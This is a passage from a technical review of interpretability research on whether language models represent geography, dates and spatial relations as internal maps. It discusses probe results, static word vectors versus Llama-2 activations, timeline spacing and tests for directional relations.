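The idea is older than transformers. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, guessed that writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together. They computed vectors for 50 large US cities from samples of three newspapers, using latent semantic analysis, an early method that compresses a table of which words occur in which paragraphs. They then arranged the cities on a plane, without using their coordinates, so that the distances between them matched the dissimilarities of their vectors as closely as possible. One axis correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet of paper, the average marked positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 and 0.83.

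An arrangement of this kind has no fixed orientation, so it fits a map with north and south reversed just as well. Louwerse and Zwaan also worried that, because news stories often open with a city and its state, the word "Tennessee" might be all that connects Memphis to Nashville. They repeated the analysis on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other, and found correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. This makes state names a less likely explanation, although writers may also list cities from the same state together.

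In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) found that word associations in text carry some information about where cities lie. For 25 European capitals in eight languages, they took the cosine similarity between a city's static vector and the vector for "north", and subtracted its similarity to "south". True latitude explained 24% of the variance in this "linguistic latitude", and true longitude explained 10% of the variance in the east-west version. They then asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities was further north. The difference in linguistic latitude was a better predictor of response speed than the difference in true latitude, but the true difference better predicted whether the answers were correct. In a second task, with a map on the screen, the linguistic measure was only slightly better at predicting speed.

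*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) made the first large comparison with transformers, using probes fitted to 3,527 cities. A linear probe on word2vec vectors had an average error 50% smaller than a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates. For five transformers of the time, the reduction ranged from 36% to 56%. When the probe was a small neural network, word2vec had the largest reduction, 67%. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, small enough to identify the continent but not much more. Cities in the same country also had more similar vectors than cities in different countries. In word2vec, the average cosine similarities were 0.51 and 0.24, respectively.

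Gurnee and Tegmark blamed the small size of these models, but they did not test static word vectors on their own dataset. Their results therefore do not show how much of Llama-2's map such vectors could reproduce.

### A map from country labels

Suppose a model represents a city only by its country, using perpendicular vectors f, g and s of length 1 for France, Germany and Spain. Paris and Marseille both get the vector f. Their latitudes are 48.9 and 43.3, which average 46.1. The average for Berlin and Munich (52.5 and 48.1) is 50.3, and for Madrid and Seville (40.4 and 37.4) it is 38.9. A probe with weights 46.1·f + 50.3·g + 38.9·s places every city at its country's average latitude. Its R² for the six cities is 0.82, even though the vectors don't encode whether France is north or south of Spain.

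The same vectors would fit a false map equally well. If Germany and Spain traded places on the map, exchanging two of the probe's weights would again give an R² of 0.82. If the model instead stored latitude itself along one direction, the best linear formula for the false map would have an R² of 0.36.

Gurnee and Tegmark, who raised this objection, expected Llama-2 to have nearly perpendicular features for countries. The question is whether it has anything more.

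### Static vectors on the Llama-2 dataset

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz reran the probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places with static word vectors instead of model activations. The simplest version, which averages the vectors of the words in a name, gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, depending on the embedding method.

Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. It learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to that article and the articles linked with it. These entity vectors reached an R² of 0.79, although no network processed the names. The table compares them with two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting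 each country's average from both, so predictions based only on a place's country would score 0.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
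| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

A place's true country predicts its coordinates better than any of these models does. Barenholtz predicted each test place from the average coordinates of the other places in its country, which gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country. On the slightly larger set of places with a GloVe vector, this raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. An R² near 0.9 on world places is therefore not evidence that a model represents where places are within a country.

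Much of Llama-2-7B's information also overlaps with the static vectors. Barenholtz fitted a linear map from the static vectors to the activations and subtracted its predictions from the activations. This removed at most a third of the activations' variance but lowered the probe's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same share of variance made almost no difference.

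Another test measured how much the geographic signal in GloVe depends on particular words. Removing the directions spanned by country names lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as removing those of comparable random words. Removing the directions of words such as "north" and "south" lowered it no more than removing those of random words. This probe therefore hardly depends on such words, although Gatti and colleagues could find compass directions in them.

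Comparing the entity vectors with a language model is unfair, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector is already tied to a specific place, while Llama-2 has to identify the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset, where an article about a village usually links to its district and its neighbours. Their score shows that associations can produce an R² of 0.79, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 gets its map the same way.

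The language models also compare better with the entity vectors on error in kilometres than on R². Pythia-2.8B has about the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can offset much better accuracy on the rest. Llama-2-7B's median error is 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 for the entity vectors. This is a large improvement, but it could still come mostly from putting places in the right country more often.

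### Order within countries

Across all places with a GloVe vector, Llama-2-7B's correlation within countries was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz concludes that every representation orders places within countries poorly. This matters because a map should make it possible to order towns within a country, and a country label is not enough to do so.

The low correlation is partly due to scatter. Only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, while the R² values before and after averaging by country imply that errors within countries amount to about 9% of the total variance. Together with the correlation of 0.35, these figures imply a slope of roughly 0.5, so if one town is a degree further north than another in the same country, the probe places it on average half a degree further north. The slope would be 0 if the probe used only country labels and 1 if its map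 were perfect.

The probe may also miss information that the activations contain. Because 96% of the variance in latitude is between countries, ordering places correctly within a country does little to reduce the total error that the probe minimises. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its R² was at most 0.01. This result does not favour either view, because removing country averages would also remove nearly all of a genuine coordinate code. But the new probe's correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, much higher than the original probe's. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

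So Llama-2-7B has information about position within countries, and most of it is not in the static vectors, at least not in a form that a linear map can transfer. This is the study's best evidence against a code that records only the country. It is weaker evidence against associations in general, because a model may also associate towns with states, provinces and rivers. About a quarter of the names in the dataset included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark changed "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the name would not end in the state, but attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to the last token.

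The probe on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.80 for places in the United States, even though country labels cannot distinguish them. Barenholtz did not analyse this dataset. The correlation of 0.35 comes from a probe fitted to the whole world, so it does not establish the limit of the model's information about locations within one country. State labels could still explain much of the US result, just as country labels could explain the world map, but nobody has reported how well state labels alone would predict the locations.

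### Leaving out countries and continents

If a model has only country labels, a probe fitted without France should be useless for French towns, because it cannot have learned the right weight for the France label. Leaving France out should make little difference if the model has coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test for every country and got a result in between. For Llama-2 70B, the average error (the share of predicted points closer to a place's true location than its own prediction, 0.5 for random guesses) was 0.071 with the country in the fitting set and 0.164 without it. In plots of the predictions, the probe generally put the missing country in the right position relative to others but at the wrong absolute location. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They also noted that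 a hierarchy of labels that cross national borders could produce the same result.

Continents would be one level in such a hierarchy, and that level alone may be enough to explain Llama-2's result. In Barenholtz's count, Europe and the Americas each have about 30% of the places, Asia has 22%, Oceania 11% and Africa 7%. If a probe put a French town at a random place in Europe, roughly half the European places would be closer to the town's true location than the guess was. That is about 15% of all places, or an error of 0.15. The average over all continents would be between 0.10 and 0.15. By this rough estimate, a model that encoded only the continent of each place would do at least as well as Llama-2 did.

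Barenholtz therefore left out whole continents. Every representation then did worse than guessing the average position of the places it was tested on. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and for the entity vectors it was −0.03 and −0.68.

This test is harsh for longitude, because even a model with a perfect internal globe would fail it. Suppose a model stores longitude as a single circle, and a researcher fits a linear probe to places spread evenly from 20° west to 180° east. For a town at 100° west, the probe would predict 80° east, which is on the opposite side of the world. Llama-2-7B's median longitude error of 152 degrees for the Americas is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a globe.

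The errors in latitude are harder to excuse, because Canada and Russia extend as far north as most of Europe, so the training data for a probe fitted without Europe still cover its whole range of latitudes. The probe on Llama-2-7B nevertheless missed the latitude of European places by a median of 34 degrees, about the difference between Paris and Dakar. If the activations have a latitude direction that works everywhere, the probe did not find it. It may have relied on features that correlate with latitude outside Europe, such as words for climate, and failed in Europe because the correlation does not hold there. A more constrained probe might do better.

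The results for time are different. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a century out of the fitting set, the 70B model's error for historical figures rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Barenholtz left out longer periods, and Llama-2-7B's median error for deaths between 1600 and 1814 was 97 years, about the same as the 101 years when every period was included. The errors were much larger for the earliest and latest periods, which lie outside the range of the remaining dates. A probe can therefore estimate dates within a gap in the timeline, but not beyond its ends. It could not do this if each century had only a separate label, so the vectors for neighbouring centuries must overlap. GloVe's median error for the same gap was 183 years, compared with 174 when every period was included. GloVe is much less accurate than Llama-2, but word associations can evidently produce an order as well as groups.

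### Agreement and disagreement with the symmetry view

The symmetry view also traces the maps to word associations, since Karkada and colleagues derive the geometry from co-occurrence. Their proofs are about static vectors, so they would expect Barenholtz's finding that such vectors yield a map. Both views imply that a map can form without a dedicated system for handling space.

Both views also allow the association between two places to be indirect. Karkada and colleagues' circle of months remained without co-occurrences between months, and they expect the same for geography. An earlier experiment suggests that indirect association is not always enough. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) controlled how often city names appeared together. They found that traditional word-vector models could reproduce a map only when the names co-occurred directly, while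 an instance-based model did not need direct co-occurrence. The traditional models may have needed it because the text had too few other words that varied with location in the way that seasonal words vary with the month.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a map. Karkada and colleagues count a sheet of vectors as a map if its shape follows from the distances between places, whatever process produced it. Barenholtz wants a representation to do something that grouping by vocabulary does not, such as ordering towns within a country or placing one country relative to a distant one. Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding can't show that models have a map, but does not claim that they lack one.

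There is also an empirical disagreement about the effect of borders, such as whether Paris is more closely associated with Brussels, which is nearer, or with Marseille, which is in the same country. The existing studies can't settle this, because cities in the same country are usually also close together. Liétard and colleagues found higher similarity within countries, which fits both accounts.

Some evidence suggests that co-occurrence depends on more than distance, even within one country. Louwerse and Zwaan found that each newspaper gave a less accurate map of the part of the United States where it was published. The *Los Angeles Times* was least accurate on western cities, and the two New York papers were less accurate than the *Times* on the Northeast and Midwest. The relation between distance and co-occurrence apparently depends on where the writer is. A large training set includes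 writers from many places, but in unequal numbers.

### Nested regions or smooth distance

A country label is one level of a hierarchy that runs from continents down to neighbourhoods. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart, who also worked on the translation-symmetry proof, study what happens when co-occurrence depends on distance in a tree. They use WordNet, a database that lists "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal", and measure the distance between two words in steps along the branches. Average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with this distance.

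Applied to places, the idea works like this. Take Paris, Marseille, Berlin and Munich, and suppose that the co-occurrence table has 1 for each city with itself, 0.6 for two cities in the same country and 0.2 for two in different countries. The list (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, and it separates France from Germany. The lists (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.4. The first of these separates Paris from Marseille and is zero in Germany, while the second separates the German cities and is zero in France. (As with the seasons, subtracting the average removes the constant list.)

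Nava and Wyart prove the general version for trees in which every branch splits in two. If co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the leading components separate the largest branches first, then progressively smaller ones. On many small trees from WordNet, they confirm this order for word2vec and for the output vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

A hierarchy of regions and a smooth distance kernel make similar predictions for the first few components, since both start with broad differences, such as east versus west. The kernel's finer components are waves that continue across borders, whereas each of the hierarchy's finer components can be confined to one region. Within the smallest regions, the hierarchy predicts no arrangement, because every pair of places there has the same co-occurrence.

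Llama-2-7B's representations of places are ordered within countries, which rules out a hierarchy that stops at the country. Adding provinces and districts could account for much of that order, and a hierarchy with enough levels is hard to distinguish from a smooth map except near borders. Nava and Wyart did not test places, and they class geographic location as a continuous attribute, like the time of year. So there is no direct evidence yet that nested regions fit places better than distance does. The best guess is a mixture, in which co-occurrence falls with distance and drops further at a border.

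A test could start with the same comparison that the symmetry view needs, between equally distant pairs of cities within a country and across a border. If border pairs had much lower co-occurrence and distance made little difference within countries, nested regions would be the better description. The next step would be to build one co-occurrence table from distance and another from regions, for the same cities, and compute the leading components of each. Components with equal eigenvalues can mix freely, so comparing them one by one would be misleading. Nava and Wyart instead compare the whole subspaces that the first k components span, with the score

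g(k) = ‖UᵀV‖² / k,

where the columns of U and V are the first k components of the model's vectors and of the prediction. The score is 1 if the two subspaces coincide. For n cities, it would average about k/n if they were unrelated. To separate the two tables, k would have to be large enough to reach differences inside countries.

Places whose associations conflict with their location would make good test cases, as Barenholtz suggests. Kaliningrad belongs to Russia but lies between Poland and Lithuania. A model that relied on a country label would place it far to the east, towards the average position of Russian places, while a model with a smooth map would keep it on the Baltic. However, many texts describe exactly where Kaliningrad is, so a few such cases would not be decisive.

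Training models on an invented world would give a clearer answer. Xia and colleagues' imaginary grid had no countries, but researchers could add borders to it and write text in which places in the same country appear together more often, regardless of distance. After training one model on this text, they could redraw the borders, rewrite the text to match, train a second model and check whether the places' positions in its vectors differed from those in the first.

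## Whether distances are preserved evenly

A map can put every town in the right order while stretching some regions and squeezing others. Nested regions would cause this distortion, because two towns on either side of a border would have more different vectors than two towns the same distance apart within one country. Exact translation symmetry rules it out. If the inner product of two positions' vectors depends only on their separation Δ, through a kernel C, the squared distance between the vectors is 2C(0) − 2C(Δ) everywhere on the map. A coordinate code also preserves distances evenly, because a shift by Δ always adds the same vector. Measuring whether the same separation always gives the same distance between vectors therefore tests for symmetry, but does not distinguish a coordinate code from a wave code.

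### From cosine similarity to length along a curve

The vectors for years or dates usually lie on a curve, so the straight line between two distant dates cuts across it. The distance along the curve is easier to compare with the time between the dates. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out when that distance should be proportional to the time.

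They treat a feature, such as the year, as a set of values with a distance d between them. Each value z has its own vector φ(z) of length 1, which changes continuously with z. Their main hypothesis is that for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on distance:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²), with g′(0) < 0.

The function g must be the same everywhere and smooth, but it can otherwise have almost any shape. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, this is close to −2g′(0)·d² when d is small, so a short step has length √(−2g′(0))·d. Adding up the steps gives the theorem:

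length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the original distance.

For example, if the 365 dates lie on a circle of radius 1, the factor is 2π/365, so each day adds about 0.0172 to the length at any time of year. The result also holds if the curve bends through many dimensions. If the representation is a surface, the shortest paths in the space it represents correspond to the shortest paths on the surface.

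The exponential kernel that fits months and years in Wikipedia does not quite satisfy the hypothesis. It has a sharp peak at zero, so the squared distance between neighbours grows in proportion to the time d between them instead of d², and the curve's measured length increases without limit as the steps get finer. Keeping only the first few waves rounds off the peak. The spacing then stays even on a ring, but not on a line with two ends. With σ = 0.5, a curve made of the first three waves covers only a little over half as much length per year at its ends as in the middle. A plot of a few components can therefore look squeezed at both ends even if the text is perfectly symmetric.

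Modell and colleagues use two tests. In the direct test, they plot the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors against the squared distance and compute Chatterjee's ξ, a coefficient that reaches 1 if the similarity is an exact function of the distance. In the indirect test, they link each vector to its nearest neighbours, take the shortest route through the links as the length along the curve, and compute the Pearson correlation between that length and the original distance.

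### A timeline that stretches towards the present

The tests on calendar years used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, isolated the part that concerns years. The years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.97. Later years were further apart than earlier ones, so plain calendar distance failed the tests.

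A revised distance worked much better. Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of the model's release, and took differences between these values. The Pearson correlation was then 0.99 and ξ was 0.84. On this scale, the distance from 1989 to 1999 is log(30/20) = 0.41 and that from 1900 to 1910 is log(119/109) = 0.09, so the later decade is 4.6 times as long.

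The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks. Any curve becomes evenly spaced if each year is relabeled with its position along it, so some revised distance was bound to pass the indirect test. The fact that such a simple formula passed is more informative, as is the high ξ, since the direct test requires the curve to bend the same way throughout. The squeezing at the ends described above cannot explain the result, because it would have made the 1990s shorter.

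The stretched timeline is evidence against symmetry under calendar shifts, but it may be symmetric under rescaling of the time before 2019. On the logarithmic scale, two steps are equally long if they shrink that time by the same factor. Going from 1919 to 1969 halves it from 100 years to 50, and going from 1959 to 1989 halves it from 60 to 30. Waves in log(2019 − year) would have exactly this symmetry.

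Dates within the year are spaced more evenly. In vectors from an OpenAI text embedding model, the distance between two dates along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, counted the short way round the year. Cosine similarity did not follow the calendar for dates far apart, which the theorem allows. Modell and colleagues also compared the vectors for colour names with distances around the colour wheel and found only weak support for even spacing. In both cases they had to reduce the vectors to their first few principal components before a simple distance fitted, and they found clear structure in the components they left out. The nearest-neighbour links can also create false shortcuts across a curve, and these often have to be removed by hand.

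Other models also seem to treat years near the present as further apart. *The Other Mind* asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. For most of them, the best predictor was a logarithmic distance measured from 2025, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. These ratings do not directly measure how the activations are spaced. The study also plotted vectors from three text embedding models in a few dimensions, and years in the distant past and future crowded together. Edge effects could produce some of that crowding, but they would not explain why the original vectors for future years were so similar. The study attributes that similarity to the lack of documented events to tell those years apart.

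Some evidence supports even spacing. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared several shapes that models might use to represent the dates of twentieth-century events, such as the day Pius X became Pope. An evenly spaced semicircle fitted best in all four instruction-tuned models in their resampling test. However, their logarithmic alternatives placed early dates further apart, so they did not test a timeline that places recent dates further apart.

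Logarithmic spacing is common for quantities that start at zero. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found it for numbers, durations and lengths from 1 metre to 1,000 kilometres. In the best layers of a Llama model, differences in logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances between the representations of numbers, while plain differences explained 14% to 32%. A likely cause is that small numbers are much more common in text. This result does not predict how a map would stretch, because it concerns lengths rather than places, and longitude has no natural zero. Cacioli also found that the two main models did no better than chance at comparing lengths or durations, so uneven spacing is evidence about symmetry but little evidence of what a model can do.

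### Degrees and kilometres

For places, equal intervals can mean equal numbers of degrees or equal distances on the ground. A degree of latitude covers about 111 kilometres everywhere, but a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, to 85 kilometres at 40° north and 56 at 60° north. A chart that spaces degrees evenly therefore stretches the ground from east to west, by a factor of 1.3 at Madrid's latitude and 2 at Helsinki's.

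The chart also distorts distances across the date line. It puts Suva, in Fiji, 350 degrees of longitude from Apia, in Samoa, although the two cities are about 1,150 kilometres apart.

A globe avoids both problems. jacob_drori looked for one in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by converting the positions of landmarks into x, y and z coordinates and fitting a linear probe to predict them from activations 70% of the way through the model. For landmarks not used to fit the probe, the predicted points were on average 535 miles (about 860 kilometres) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. jacob_drori left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset because the model had named the wrong country for them. This may have helped the probe, since a representation based on countries would be least accurate for those places.

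The probe shows that the activations contain more than a flat map, because the globe's x coordinate is largest near the Greenwich meridian and decreases to both the east and the west, which no linear function of longitude can reproduce. It does not show that the model represents the Earth as a globe rather than a flat map, since the same activations also gave a good flat map. Country labels, a mesh of reference points or a long series of waves would all let a probe recover both.

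The flat map's success is not evidence against a globe either, because few landmarks are near the date line. If every landmark were at one of three longitudes, one each in the Americas, Europe and East Asia, a weighted sum of the sine and cosine of longitude, plus a constant, would match all three exactly.

### Four shapes for the world's cities

Tiblias and colleagues compared flat and curved maps directly. They gave three small models prompts that placed three people in three cities and ended with "The person who lives closest to Luke is", and took the activation on the last token of Luke's city. The analysis used activations only from prompts that the models answered correctly. The models named the right person in 49% to 55% of cases, hardly better than guessing between the other two people.

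The method starts with a formula for the distance between cities. It arranges the cities in three dimensions so that their distances match the formula as closely as possible, then fits a linear map from the activations to that arrangement. The score uses cities outside the fitting set and is −log S, where

S = Σ(distance after the linear map − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)².

A higher score means a better fit. The four formulas were flat distance in degrees, straight-line distance on a cylinder, straight-line distance through a sphere, and great-circle distance over the sphere's surface.

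| Model | Sphere, straight line | Great circle | Better of flat and cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.285 | 2.118 | 2.071 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.135 | 1.975 | 1.906 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.248 | 2.073 | 2.070 |

The sphere fits best in every model, but the differences are small. If the logarithm is natural, Llama's typical error is 32% of the typical distance with the sphere and 35% with great-circle distance.

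The method also puts great-circle distance at a disadvantage. If four points are evenly spaced around the equator, neighbours are about 10,000 kilometres apart and opposite points 20,000. In a space with straight-line distances, a point 10,000 kilometres from each of two opposite points must be exactly halfway between them. The other two points would then be in the same place, yet they should also be 20,000 kilometres apart. No set of vectors can reproduce these distances, so the sphere's advantage over the great circle may come entirely from the geometry of the test.

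The sphere's advantage over the flat chart is more meaningful, since either shape fits exactly in three dimensions. However, country labels might still produce this advantage. Russia and Canada span many degrees of longitude, but those degrees cover much less ground there than at the equator. Replacing each of their cities with the country's centre therefore causes a relatively larger error on the flat chart than on the sphere. Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that models may hold several geometries at once and use different ones for different tasks.

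### Distances without a probe

A fitted map is poorly suited to measuring unevenness, because fitting pushes it towards the proportions the researcher chose. Distances between the original vectors avoid this problem. Srinivasagan and Georges (2026), in *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings*, measured them for 820 German railway stations in BERT, a family of language models from 2018. The correlation between vector distance and great-circle distance was 0.32 in the base model and 0.30 in the large one, so great-circle distance explained about a tenth of the variance. When they trained the large model further on text with coordinates inserted after each station's name, the correlation rose to 0.55.

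The weak correlation does not show that the map is uneven. Station names differ in many ways besides location, and Srinivasagan and Georges point out that BERT splits a name such as Ingolstadt into fragments that mean little on their own. These differences could weaken the correlation even if the map were perfectly even. Newer models might also do much better.

The main views make different predictions about how much the vectors should change from one town to another:

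| What the vectors encode | One degree east at 60° north, compared with the equator | Effect of a border | Effect of having more text about a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude in degrees | same change | none | none |
| Waves from a kernel of ground distance | smaller change | none | none, if co-occurrence relative to chance stays the same |
| Mesh of reference points | depends on their spacing | none, unless the points follow borders | larger change, if there are more points |
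| Nested regions | depends on the boundaries crossed | sudden jump | larger change, if there are more subdivisions |

No published study seems to have measured north–south and east–west scaling separately at different latitudes. One way to do it would be to take pairs of towns up to a few hundred kilometres apart and fit the squared distance between their activations, without a probe, as

D² = n + a·(kilometres north–south)² + b·(kilometres east–west)² + c·B,

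where B is 1 if a border separates the towns and 0 otherwise. The constant n absorbs differences unrelated to location, such as the length of the name. If the model stores degrees, b should be four times as large at 60° north as at the equator, while a stays the same. If it follows ground distance, neither should change. A map with a and b constant but unequal would still be symmetric under shifts on a small flat region, though not under rotations.

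A large c would be evidence for associations with countries. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar comparison for numbers, between a smooth logarithmic distance and the same distance plus a fixed jump wherever the number of digits changes. On a map, the smooth part should be allowed to curve, because otherwise c could reflect a bend in the kernel.

Fitting the same formula to co-occurrence in the training text would help identify the cause of any unevenness. If the vectors come from text statistics, they should be stretched in the same places as the co-occurrence data, whereas a model that has worked out coordinates could have a more even map. The same test applies to the stretched timeline. If text statistics explain the stretching, 1998 and 1999 should appear together less often, relative to chance, than 1908 and 1909.

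## How models encode directions and changes of viewpoint

The latitude of Paris is the same for every observer, but left and right depend on the viewpoint. A cup to the left of a lamp for one person is to the right of it for someone across the table. Speakers can state a direction in three frames of reference. The absolute frame uses the compass, the relative frame uses the viewer's left and right, and the intrinsic frame uses an object's own front and back, as in "the bicycle is behind the car". When the viewer turns around, only the relative directions change. A model that handled these relations geometrically would store "left of" as a displacement from one object to the other and rotate it when the viewpoint turned.

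### Relations as displacements

An arrow to the left cancels an equal arrow to the right, so the vectors for opposite relations should point in opposite directions. The vectors for "left" and "above" should be at right angles, and their sum should be the vector for "above and left". Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for all three properties in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They combined 61 household objects and six relations into sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and recorded the activation on the last word. Their definition of a spatial world model covers object positions but explicitly excludes rotation and distance, so the results apply to a fixed viewpoint.

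A linear probe identified the relation with 100% accuracy at all three layers that Tehenan and colleagues report. This means little, because the relation word is in the sentence and attention can copy it forward. The arrangement of the six relations' vectors is more informative. The table compares opposite pairs at layer 24, both in the full 3,072-dimensional space and after projection onto a few principal components. The last column comes from a steering test, in which they added a relation's vector to the activation and checked whether the model then named that relation.

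| Opposite pair | Cosine, full space | Cosine, after projection | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| above / below | 0.45 | 0.978 | 100% / 100% |
| left / right | 0.96 | 0.997 | 100% / 79% |
| in front of / behind | 0.11 | 0.995 | 62% / 5% |

Tehenan and colleagues publish positive cosines for pairs of opposite directions, presumably because they reversed one vector of each pair before comparing them. They do not say so, but their text gives the vector for "below" as roughly the negative of the vector for "above", and their plots show opposites on opposite sides. Without a reversal, the cosines would mean that left and right point in almost the same direction. If the vectors were reversed, left and right are close to exact opposites in the full space, above and below are only partly opposite, and "in front of" and "behind" are nearly perpendicular.

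The evidence that models represent vertical and horizontal directions at right angles is weak. In a smaller Llama model, the cosines between "above" and "left" and between "below" and "right" were 0.06 to 0.10, or angles of 84 to 87 degrees. But two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.02, so the directions for any two unrelated words might be too.

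For the third property, Tehenan and colleagues added the average activations for two relations and compared the sum with the average activation for sentences that state both. Over the four diagonals in the vertical plane, the average cosine was 0.993 after projection but only 0.395 in the full space. With all three axes, the cosines ranged from 0.82 to nearly 1 after projection and from 0.25 to 0.41 in the full space.

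The gap means that addition works only in a small part of the vector. The sum and the diagonal's own vector each have a part inside the projected plane and a part outside it. If the outside parts are unrelated, they contribute nothing to the inner product, and the full cosine is 0.993 times the share of the squared length that lies inside the plane. That share must then be about 40%. The other 60% might encode the wording of the sentence or the kind of object, and adding two relations does not reproduce it.

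Even inside the plane, the sum has the right direction but the wrong length. For "above and left", it is within one degree of the diagonal's vector but 7.5 units away from it, compared with 14.5 in the full space. Because the angle is so small, nearly all of the 7.5 units must come from a difference in length. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so it does not detect this error, which makes the displacement end in the wrong place.

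A simpler explanation for the addition is that the activation may have one feature for each relation word. A sentence that puts one object above and to the left of another contains both words, so the diagonal's vector would resemble the sum, just as a vector for "red and round" might resemble the sum of the vectors for "red" and "round". These word features need not have anything to do with space.

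The steering test does not rule this out. It succeeded in 74.3% of 600 cases, but success meant only that the model named the injected relation, so a vector that made the word "above" more likely would have been enough. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" was hard to steer because it covers several tokens, but that does not explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse, or why "to the left of" worked every time. Another possible reason is that they built the steering vectors from the projected space, where "behind" is almost exactly the reverse of "in front of", unlike in the full space.

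### Adding displacements across sentences

A stricter test chains relations between different objects. If B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D, the left and right steps cancel and E is directly behind A. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two model families on questions like this one, with three to ten facts, in English, Chinese and Arabic. In English, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right answer from four options 49% of the time. A linear probe for the displacement from the first object to the last reached an R² of 0.37 in this model and 0.38 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

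A model could reach this R² without computing any object's position. An and colleagues' published algorithm places each new object relative to a randomly chosen earlier one. A question has 6.5 facts on average, and about 2.8 of them lie on the chain from the first object to the last. A model could ignore which objects the facts connect and simply subtract the number of "rights" from the number of "lefts", then do the same for the other axes. This tally shares 2.8/6.5 of its variance with the true displacement, which gives an R² of about 0.42. The probes' scores are therefore not evidence that the models follow the chain.

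### Which object is on the left

A tally of relation words also cannot distinguish "the cup is left of the lamp" from "the lamp is left of the cup". To answer correctly, a model has to link each position to an object and keep track of which object the question is about. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested this by swapping either the objects' positions in the scene or their roles in the question. Each swap should reverse the answer. Two versions of Vicuna got 50% of the original questions right by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but they never got both a question and its swapped version right.

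Song and colleagues mainly study vision–language models, which accept images as well as text, but they also tested the underlying language models on written descriptions of the same scenes. They took the activation on an object's name in the question and subtracted the average activation for that kind of object, such as a red circle. They then averaged the results over all objects in the same position. This gave one vector for each position, such as "left" or "right", which they call a location ID.

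To find the relation, they subtract the activation of the reference object from that of the target (the object the question asks about) and project the difference onto the line from the left ID to the right ID. The sign of the result predicts the relation on new examples. A displacement should behave like this difference, staying the same if both objects move by the same amount and reversing if they exchange roles.

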